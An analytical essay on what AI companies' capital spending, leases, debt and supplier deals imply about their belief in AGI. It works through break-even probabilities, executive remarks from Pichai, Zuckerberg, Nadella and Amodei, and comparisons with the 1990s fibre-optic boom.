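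Now suppose that the prize exists only if AGI arrives. It is then worth 900, and a company that stayed out while its rival spent loses 200. If both companies think AGI has a 20% chance, the expected values are the ones in the table. An analyst who assumes that each company expects at least to recover its 100 from an even chance of the prize would calculate:

p × 450 = 100, so p = 22%

But the company compares the loss from racing with the loss from staying out:

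p × 450 − 100 = −p × 200, so p = 15%

The companies believe the probability of AGI is 20% and would still have spent at 16%, but the analyst infers from their spending that they believe it is at least 22%. If staying out cost them 900 instead of 200, they would have spent even at 8%. If ordinary AI products alone threatened more than 100 of a company's existing business, it would spend even if it thought AGI was impossible.

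Fear of rivals lowers the probability of AGI that a company needs to justify racing, but a race for AGI alone would not start without some belief in AGI. At a 10% chance of AGI, with the original loss of 200, a company facing a determined rival would expect to lose 55 by racing and only 20 by staying out.

In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially optimal level. The social optimum includes customers' gains as well as companies' profits, so companies can lose money in a race that benefits everyone else. They also found that markets may produce research that is too fast and takes too few risks, which resembles Cahn's complaint that nearly everyone is scaling up language models.

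Some duplication is worthwhile. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* explains that when nobody knows which project will succeed, a second attempt raises the chance that one of them does. The two-company example omits this benefit because its prize is worth 180 however many companies compete.

*Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) separates belief from behaviour more clearly. In its model, two companies choose between a traditional research method and a new one, and they agree on how likely the new one is to work. If patents protect the winner and one company is better at exploiting the new method, the companies duplicate more work on it than a cartel with the same belief would. Evenly matched companies do not, unlike those in the earlier two-company example, probably because companies in this model choose a method rather than whether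 to spend at all.

A company that has fallen behind may also give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* models a race in which a follower with almost as good a chance of winning as the leader will not compete unless it can jump ahead. AI companies evidently can jump ahead, since OpenAI regained the lead with Astra after about a year, so followers giving up is unlikely to stop the race soon.

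### What executives say about building too much

On 23 July, during Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst at Barclays asked whether the industry might have built too much by the following year. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, replied that for his company "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He did not mention AGI, but argued that surplus infrastructure would remain useful across Alphabet's businesses for a long time. In the break-even formula, this amounts to claiming that data centres would be worth nearly their full cost without AGI. If so, the spending implies only a low probability of AGI.

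Alphabet was spending $13 billion a quarter when Pichai said this, and $35.7 billion by the first quarter of 2026. It is less obvious that search, YouTube and ordinary cloud customers could absorb a surplus on that scale.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has made a similar argument that does depend on advanced AI. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’* (Smith, 2025) reports a September 2025 interview in which he said that wasting that much money would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He argued that Meta would be out of position if it planned for superintelligence in five years and it became possible in three. Fortune (2025) reports that he considered missing out on AI a far greater risk than losing money in a bubble.

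Zuckerberg was ranking two risks, and his ranking is compatible with many probabilities of early superintelligence. Suppose building quickly wastes $200 billion if superintelligence doesn't come early, and building slowly costs Meta $2 trillion if it does. Building quickly is then the better choice at any probability above 9%. If building slowly would cost only $500 billion, the threshold rises to 29%.

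Companies may also announce totals chosen to please an audience. At a White House dinner that month, Zuckerberg said that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A live microphone then caught him telling President Trump that he hadn't been sure "what number you wanted to go with". Meta's finance chief later said that the total covered all of the company's planned American investment, including business operations, so it includes much that is not a bet on AI.

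Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, expected companies to build too much computing capacity and planned to profit from it. In Patel's February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, he said that "there will be overbuild" and that he was thrilled to be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028 because prices would fall. He also dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real test. His forecast of a glut has not yet been tested, but in October 2026 Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply.

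In November 2025 Nadella said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a company may build ahead of demand only if it has a sensible plan for that demand. An analyst in the same interview had cut his forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5. Nadella said he had not wanted to depend on one AI laboratory or fill his data centres with a single generation of chips. Oracle took much of the business Microsoft turned down. Semafor reports that Nadella also thought it wildly unlikely that one model would win the whole market.

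Microsoft's decision is a counterexample to the race. A company that doubts there will be a single winner has less to fear from a rival's head start, so it can let the rival build. Microsoft kept spending heavily, but Nadella attributed the spending mostly to ordinary cloud demand.

### Who bears the losses

Managers approve data centres, and shareholders bear most of the loss if they fail. In the first illustration of the break-even formula, a project costs 1 and is worth 0.7 without AGI and 4 with it. Shareholders gain 3 or lose 0.3, so they break even at a probability of 9%. Suppose that managers share fully in any gain but feel only half of their share of any loss. They break even when

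p × 3 = (1 − p) × 0.15, so p = about 5%

This effect can also make spending understate belief in AGI. Managers who think they would lose their jobs over a visible failure might feel the loss twice as strongly as shareholders do, and would want a probability of about 17% before building.

When a founder has voting control, a company's spending is weaker evidence of what its other shareholders believe. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Other shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't outvote him. His large stake makes his decisions good evidence of his own beliefs, but he may also want to build superintelligence for reasons besides profit.

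AI laboratories' need to raise money could inflate their revenue forecasts as well as their claims about AGI. Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella in November 2025 whether he believed the laboratories' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue in 2027–28. Nadella answered that a laboratory trying to raise money has to "put some numbers out there", but added that OpenAI and Anthropic had performed well so far. Such forecasts can still be accurate, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had already reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026.

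A laboratory that acts on an exaggerated forecast also takes a serious risk. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying in February 2026 that if Anthropic bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic has since committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, presumably spread over many years. Amodei's warning is some reason to think these commitments reflect a real forecast, because he understood that buying too much could bankrupt the company.

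Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing the most are often the ones making the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive. Their forecasts justify their spending, and their spending makes the forecasts look credible, so an observer should not count the two as independent evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability of AGI by some date, and one piece of evidence doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, raising the probability to 18%. A second, independent piece of equal strength would raise it to 31%, but one that merely repeats the first should leave it at 18%.

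This criticism fits Meta and the laboratories better than it fits Amazon and Microsoft, which spend more than Meta but talk about AGI much less. But whatever Nadella thinks of AGI milestones, part of Microsoft's order book depends on laboratories that take them seriously.

Sarma and colleagues also note that a few hyperscalers control much of the capital and have few other uses for it that are as attractive. A company with tens of billions of dollars to invest may build data centres at a modest expected return because the alternatives look worse. Its spending could then rise with its cash flow even if its view of AI stayed the same.

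### Circular finance

The same confidence can appear in several companies' accounts, as OpenAI's deals illustrate. Milmo reports that OpenAI signed a $300 billion data centre deal with Oracle. To pay for the next year's construction, Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 and raised $30 billion of it within days, according to Wachter and Wachter. Nvidia invests in OpenAI in return for shares, while OpenAI pays Nvidia for data centre chips.

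Money can flow from Nvidia to OpenAI, then to Oracle, and back to Nvidia. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, Oracle's capital spending and Nvidia's sales all depend partly on OpenAI's ability to pay, so they are not three independent signs of confidence in AI. The Oracle contract was worth about fifteen times OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025.

A supplier's investment in an AI laboratory can be weak evidence that the supplier believes in AGI. Suppose that Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia gets its cash back, so it has in effect exchanged chips for shares with a stated value of $10 billion. Patel put Nvidia's margin at 75% in his November interview with Nadella, which implies that the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia makes a profit if the shares turn out to be worth more than that, a quarter of its apparent investment.

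The calculation assumes that Nvidia could not have sold those chips to anyone else. If other customers would have paid cash for them, Nvidia gives up $10 billion of sales, and its investment is about as strong a sign of belief in AGI as any other. Circular finance is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that spending reflects such belief when chips are plentiful.

Alphabet has disclosed exact amounts for a related kind of support, in which it guarantees certain obligations of outside companies that build data centres and energy supplies. Wachter and Wachter find that it had made $37.4 billion of these commitments by the end of March 2026, and they also find a new framework for another $33.3 billion. In April Alphabet completed a $15.3 billion agreement with one provider under that framework. It has also agreed to supply several gigawatts of its own AI chips to customers' sites. Where a guarantee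 supports a building that houses those chips, Alphabet is helping to finance its own sales.

The $70.7 billion total is about 39% of the $180 billion that Alphabet then expected to spend on capex in 2026. But Alphabet has to pay on a guarantee only if a builder fails to pay. If the chance of default were 10% and Alphabet recovered half the money, the expected cost would be about $3.5 billion. An outside builder may therefore spend tens of billions of dollars because of a guarantee that costs Alphabet little.

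### Debt and leases

Borrowing can also make a project attractive at a lower probability of AGI. Suppose the owner of the project that costs 1 sets up a separate company, contributes 0.2 and borrows 0.8. If AGI doesn't arrive, the lenders take the remaining 0.7 and have no claim on the owner's other assets. Ignoring interest, the owner now loses 0.2 instead of 0.3 and still gains 3 with AGI. The break-even probability falls from 9% to 6%, because the lenders bear the other 0.1 of the loss. If they charge enough interest to make up for it, the break-even probability returns to 9%.

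The effect of debt therefore depends on whether lenders charge enough for the risk. Dubach cites a December 2025 memo by the investor Howard Marks, who noticed that lenders were offering easier terms to keep deals coming. That suggests some may have been charging too little.

*AI infrastructure spending boom* (Sharma and Weissberger) reports that technology companies issued more than $75 billion of AI-related corporate bonds in two months of late 2025, and that Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI use separate companies to keep some debt off their own balance sheets. Meta raised $29.9 billion from ordinary bonds in November, in addition to its private loans for the Louisiana data centre. Meta keeps the risk on these bonds because it must repay the lenders from its advertising profits if the data centres disappoint.

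Sharma and Weissberger also cite a Bank of America projection that AI capex will take up to 94% of operating cash flow by 2026. In Dubach's version, the 94% is a share of operating cash flow after dividends and share buybacks. The difference matters because a company can stop buying back shares and pay for more data centres without borrowing.

Microsoft's future commitments have grown mainly through leases. Its signed leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $155.1 billion in December and $196.6 billion in March 2026. Some will not begin until its 2031 fiscal year. Alphabet's equivalent total rose from $58.5 billion to $75.6 billion in the first three months of 2026.

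These leases show that Microsoft expects to need the space, and they suggest that Nadella did not wait for the glut he had predicted. An analyst can also count the same project twice, first as the landlord's construction spending and again when the lease begins, because Microsoft may then record the building as an addition to its own property.

Many hyperscalers have signed contracts with customers as well as leases. At the end of March 2026, Microsoft's commercial customers had contracted for $627 billion of future business, and Google Cloud had a backlog of $460 billion. Oracle's comparable total was $553 billion in its quarterly report that month. Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed the growth to strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. According to Sharma and Weissberger, Andy Jassy of Amazon has said that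 customers start paying for new capacity as soon as Amazon installs it.

Contracts of this size make it hard to argue that the hyperscalers are building only out of fear or vanity. But the contracts will produce revenue only if the customers can pay. If Oracle's total includes the whole OpenAI deal, more than half of that total comes from one laboratory that still needs outside money. Microsoft has made its backlog safer by seeking a wider range of customers.

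### Hype and the fibre-optic boom

"Hype" is a useful explanation only if it is testable. It could mean that investors expect rapid growth to last longer than the evidence warrants, in which case their forecasts should be too high on average, especially after the fastest growth. It could also mean that people invest because an exciting story spreads, in which case spending should rise as more people repeat the story, even without new facts about customers or technology.

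The fibre-optic boom of the 1990s fits both versions. Telecommunications companies built networks on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Dubach cites the researcher Andrew Odlyzko, who traced the claim to misleading statements from the telecoms company WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNET. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, which multiplies it by about 8 over three years rather than by about 2,000.

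Investors were right to expect enormous demand, since traffic was doubling every year, but they lost money because they built for a much faster rate. In 2001 customers were using only 5% of the installed fibre capacity. At one doubling a year, traffic would have filled it in a little over four years, but Dubach says that filling it took about a decade and that several dozen companies went bankrupt in the meantime. Better equipment, which let each fibre carry more, may partly explain the longer delay.

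Delay can cause a loss even if all the expected revenue eventually arrives. For an investor who requires a 10% annual return, a dollar that comes ten years late is worth 39 cents. AI companies have less time to wait for demand than the fibre companies had, because fibre remained usable until demand caught up. Most of today's chips will not last that long, although the buildings and power supplies might.

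The telecoms boom also weakens one of Sarma and colleagues' arguments for taking AI investment seriously. They think investors' "skin in the game" sets current AI spending apart from earlier hype, because it is vastly larger than in the expert-system boom of the 1980s, when the most ambitious project received about $500 million over a decade. But telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion, in 2000 dollars, and still relied on a false growth rate. Investors can fail to check the facts even when the sums at stake give them a reason to.

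Forecasts about AI have not yet failed in the same way. In his February 2025 interview, Patel noted that Microsoft's annual AI revenue was $13 billion and, on trend, would grow tenfold in about four years. Steady growth at that rate would have brought it to roughly $27 billion by March 2026, but the actual annualised figure was $37 billion. Spending forecasts have also been too low. According to Sharma and Weissberger, UBS forecast $571 billion of AI capex worldwide in 2026, and later forecast $1 trillion.

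These results are evidence against the claim that investors have extrapolated too far, but they don't settle it. Forecasts based on past growth usually look accurate until growth slows. Hype could also explain why spending was higher than UBS expected, and some of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, in which Microsoft has invested.

Dubach notes that the telecoms companies that built fibre networks relied heavily on debt from the start, while today's hyperscalers earn large profits from their existing businesses. The hyperscalers can survive a mistake that would bankrupt a smaller data centre operator. This makes a wave of bankruptcies less likely, but it also lets them continue an unprofitable project for longer.

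Some of the industry's leaders expect AI to succeed and investors to lose money. Pichai said in November 2025 that there were "elements of irrationality" in the boom and that no company would be immune if it ended. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, predicted that AI would transform the economy and that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money". Fibre-optic networks also transformed the economy, and many of their investors lost money.

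## Why spending can understate belief in AGI

A company that is confident of AGI may still buy surprisingly few data centres, for instance because it doesn't know when AGI will start to bring in money. Rivalry and circular finance can have the opposite effect and make companies spend more than their belief in AGI justifies.

### Buying chips too early

Wachter and Wachter assume that equipment loses 25% of its value each year, which leaves 56% after two years and 32% after four. If a company borrows $100 billion at 8% interest to buy chips and earns nothing from them for two years, it will owe $117 billion and own chips worth $56 billion. It could go bankrupt before AGI arrives, even if it is right about AGI.

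The date of AGI can therefore matter more to a chip buyer than its probability. Suppose the chips are useful only once AGI exists. An investor who sees a 50% chance of AGI in exactly one year, and no chance after that, can expect to use 37.5% of the chips' value on average, which is half of the 75% left after a year. An investor who is certain of AGI in four years can expect to use 32%. The second investor believes in AGI more strongly but has less reason to buy now, and should probably wait three years and buy newer chips.

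### Why Amodei didn't buy more

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave about even odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. Dwarkesh Patel then asked why Anthropic was buying computing power so cautiously, since he thought anyone who believed those odds should want the largest data centre available.

Amodei answered that he was fairly sure of the technology but less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the technology by one year, two, or conceivably five. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly $10 billion annualised at the start of 2026. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he already had to decide how much computing power to have in 2027. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion a year, and buying enough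 computing power for that would mean paying $1 trillion a year for five years. Amodei thought the company would then go bankrupt if revenue fell short by only a fifth. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the annual bill.

An invented example shows how much belief this kind of caution can hide. Suppose a laboratory is certain that AGI is coming but unsure whether the revenue will arrive on time. With a small purchase, it will be worth $1.5 trillion either way. With a large one, it will be worth $2.5 trillion if the revenue is on time and nothing if it is late. The large purchase is better only if

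p × 2.5 > 1.5, so p > 60%

where p is the probability that the revenue is on time. At even odds the laboratory makes the small purchase. An outsider could learn from this that it puts p below 60%, but not that it is certain of AGI.

Patel objected that Amodei was behaving like someone who thought trillions of dollars in annual revenue were ten years away. Amodei replied that he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning that much before 2030. If he is right, a five-year contract starting at the end of 2027 would probably pay off in its last years, and Anthropic's problem would be surviving until then. Lenders who shared his forecast could fund the company in the meantime, so his caution partly reflects what he thinks lenders believe.

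The explanation is convenient for Amodei, since it makes bold forecasts compatible with modest spending. But later events suggest that Anthropic did buy too little computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Parekh, in *AI*, relays a New York Times report that Amodei said the company could grow 80-fold that year and needed more computing power. By the end of October, annualised revenue was $81 billion, and two more months at October's growth rate would take it to about $105 billion, the tenfold growth he had not dared to plan for.

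Anthropic's commitments have since risen to about $895 billion. Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected three years earlier, so a sudden change in his belief about AGI can't explain the rise. More likely, the revenue made larger purchases safe. If so, an analyst who inferred his belief in AGI from Anthropic's purchases would have concluded that it had risen sharply when it had barely changed.

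### Borrowing and building

A company can bet more than it owns only if someone lends it the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic. Investors arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue soared. Of the total, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of these loans. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%.

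The extra 2.75 percentage points also compensate the unguaranteed lenders for being repaid last if Anthropic defaults. Even if they compensated only for expected losses, those lenders would be allowing for a further loss of only about 13% over five years. The lenders evidently expect Anthropic to keep paying, which requires strong sales but not AGI.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on the largest laboratories in the near term. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both may be right, because those three companies rent out computers and don't have a hyperscaler's cash or, in most cases, a guarantor like Broadcom.

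Money also can't buy equipment that doesn't exist. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a laboratory would wait at different levels of investment:

| Investment in computing | What someone has to do | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Deliver the chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
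| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait for new computing power. At the growth rate then, OpenAI would have owned $1 trillion worth of computing power around 2030, but Epoch AI thought the longer waits would delay this until about 2035. These are rough estimates. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will take four or five years.

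The delays matter most to people who expect AGI soonest. An executive who became convinced in 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2028 could not get a new chip factory running before 2030. She could still try to outbid rivals for existing supply. Memory chips, whose rising price Cahn noted, also come from specialised factories, so similar delays probably apply to them.

Supply limits explain the industry's total spending on computing power better than they explain one company's share of it. When Patel asked about $10 trillion of computing power, Amodei said nobody could produce that much. But he expected the industry to add 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that amount to roughly triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. Anthropic could have tried to buy more of this supply, and fear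 of bankruptcy better explains why it didn't.

### Dollars and computing power

Tight supply can also hide a rise in demand. Suppose suppliers can deliver 10 gigawatts of data centres a year and companies want exactly 10 at $40 billion per gigawatt, so they spend $400 billion. The companies then become much more optimistic about AI and want 20 gigawatts at that price, but suppliers can still deliver only 10. If the price rises to $50 billion per gigawatt, which The Information reports as Jensen Huang's upper estimate, total spending rises only to $500 billion.

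Spending rises by 25% and the number of gigawatts stays the same, so neither figure shows that demand at the old price has doubled. If suppliers instead keep the price at $40 billion and put customers on a waiting list, spending doesn't rise.

Actual capacity is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI found growth of roughly six times in 2023 and some signs of a further slowdown since, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Growth in capital spending, by contrast, has sped up, from 51% in 2024 for the five companies that Wachter and Wachter follow to 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 for the four that Fitzgerald follows.

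Dividing spending growth by capacity growth gives a rough idea of what happened to prices:

- 2024: 1.51 ÷ 2.5 = 0.60, so a unit of computing power cost about 40% less than a year earlier
- 2026: 1.84 ÷ 2.5 = 0.74, so it cost about 26% less

Better chips normally make computing power cheaper, and scarcity may have slowed the fall in price. Comparing capital spending with Epoch AI's figures is crude, because the spending includes warehouses and buildings, while the figures cover chips bought by anyone in the world. But the comparison suggests that part of the recent acceleration in spending was due to price. Measured growth also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while their total computing power doubled.

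### Who would keep the gains

Even a company that knew when AGI would arrive and could buy everything it wanted would invest only for the gains it expected to keep. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers, mainly through lower prices. If AGI's owners kept the same share of $50 trillion, roughly what the world's workers earn in a year, they would receive about $1.1 trillion.

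Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blames the technology stock bubble of the 1990s on investors who overestimated how much of an innovation's benefit companies keep. The title refers to an alchemist who learns to make gold and tends to forget that gold will then become cheap. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* describes his example of an internet-era sector that makes up 5% of the economy and whose productivity growth jumps from 5% to 15% a year. If its entrepreneurs kept 90% of the benefit, their companies would gain about $6 trillion in value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2% and nothing else changed, the gain would be about $150 billion.

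Investors who make this mistake about AI will spend too much, and their spending will overstate their belief in AGI. Those who have learned from the 1990s will spend less, so an analyst who expects them to keep a third of the gains will underestimate their belief.

The 2.2% may not apply to AI. It is an average for a whole economy, and it covers only the extra profits from innovation, so data centre owners would also earn an ordinary return on their equipment. Amodei told Patel that with only a few differentiated AI companies, competition would not push profits to zero. He was thinking of Cournot competition, in which each company decides how much to sell and the total determines the price. In the simplest textbook version, three equal companies together earn 75% of what a monopolist would, and ten earn 33%.

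Open-weight models act like additional competitors and could bring the laboratories closer to the second figure. They threaten data centre owners less, because customers still need computers to run them.

Governments might also take the gains through taxes or nationalisation. The blogger Sergey's guess was a 20% chance that they let shareholders keep enough. Take the earlier project that costs 1, is worth 0.7 without AGI and 4 with it, and breaks even at 9%. Suppose that in the other 80% of cases the government takes the project and repays only its cost. The value with AGI is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, and the break-even probability is

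(1 − 0.7) ÷ (1.6 − 0.7) = 33%

An analyst who overlooked the risk of nationalisation would conclude that the builders think AGI is at least 9% likely, when they must think it is at least 33% likely. A pause in AI development would have a similar effect. If governments stopped the most advanced systems for two years just before they became profitable, the owners' equipment would be worth 56% of its original value when the pause ended.

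### What a model of full automation recommends

Erdil and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, built a model at Epoch AI that leaves out most of these obstacles. It shows how much might be worth spending if full automation were coming and the investor could count everyone's gains. The model has three linked parts:

- Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
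- More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do.
- Automation raises output, and the economy reinvests some of the increase in AI.

A single benevolent planner chooses the level of investment that maximises the present value of everyone's consumption. By default, the planner knows the future perfectly.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion, or 24% of the world's output. They explain that workers earn $50 trillion a year, so if full automation is worth about that much annually, bringing it forward by a year is worth about $50 trillion. An extra $25 trillion then pays for itself if it brings automation forward by more than six months. Epoch AI's earlier launch post, *GATE* (2025), gave a figure of nearly $20 trillion a year and called the prediction unrealistic.

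The recommended spending in Wachter and Wachter's model was about $25 trillion for 2025, roughly 66 times the $381 billion that the five companies in the paper spent that year. According to Epoch AI, AI capital spending has since approached $1 trillion a year, which is still about 4% of the recommended amount.

Potlogea and Ho tested two possible reasons why investors spend far less than a serious belief in full automation might seem to justify. They first assumed that developers ignore most of the benefits their research brings to others, which barely changed the initial investment in their model. They then added a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, and investment fell to about 15% of world output, or some $16 trillion. In this version, an investor who gives full automation a 50% chance would still spend about 40 times what the five companies spent in 2025.

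But the first test concerns the benefits of research. The planner still counts customers' gains from cheap AI services, while a company counts only what customers pay it. Nordhaus's 2.2% of the $25 trillion is $550 billion, which lies between the five companies' spending in 2025 and in 2026. The match is a coincidence, because the best level of investment need not fall in proportion to the share that investors keep. Still, a company could accept all the model's predictions about automation and spend no more than companies actually do.

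There are also good reasons to distrust the model's predictions. In empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin give odds of about one in a thousand to its default forecast of 23% world economic growth in 2027. Potlogea and Ho also consider that forecast extremely unlikely. Benzell's main objection is that Erdil and colleagues give little justification for the curve that converts computing power into automated tasks, on which everything else depends. He also criticises their assumption that every pair of tasks is equally substitutable, whether the pair is trimming hedges and driving buses or two steps of the same haircut. Fradkin adds that automating a task may be worth very little. For example, software now transcribes their podcast, but without it they would probably not have published a transcript.

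Potlogea and Ho report that other critics think the model is too cautious, because AI might improve its own software without needing many more chips. Potlogea and Ho treat the result as modest evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Epoch AI later called the $25 trillion recommendation dubious in its analysis of waiting times. The model makes rapid expansion costly but doesn't explicitly include delays for building factories and power plants.

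### The same limits without AGI

Most of these limits apply equally to companies that expect only ordinary growth, so none of this shows that companies secretly believe in AGI. Suppose one company wants 40 gigawatts because it expects AGI, another wants 15 because it expects strong demand for office software, and each can obtain only 10. Both buy 10, so an observer who thought there was a 20% chance that a given company expects AGI should still think so after seeing the purchase.

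Microsoft's chief executive dismisses claims to have reached AGI, yet the company still spent less than it wanted on its cloud business because suppliers delivered capacity late. Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity in the spring also came largely from demand by ordinary customers, many of whom were using its coding tools.

Chips lose value while a company waits for customers, and competition lowers its profits, whether it plans to sell AGI or ordinary AI products such as office software. The risk of nationalisation or an emergency pause is more specific to AGI. But fear of nationalisation would only make a believer in AGI spend more like everyone else, so it can't help an observer tell them apart.

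A company would give stronger evidence that it believes in AGI if it committed, before it had the revenue, to buying far more computing power than sales of ordinary products could pay for. The $1 trillion a year of computing power that Amodei declined to buy would have been such a commitment.
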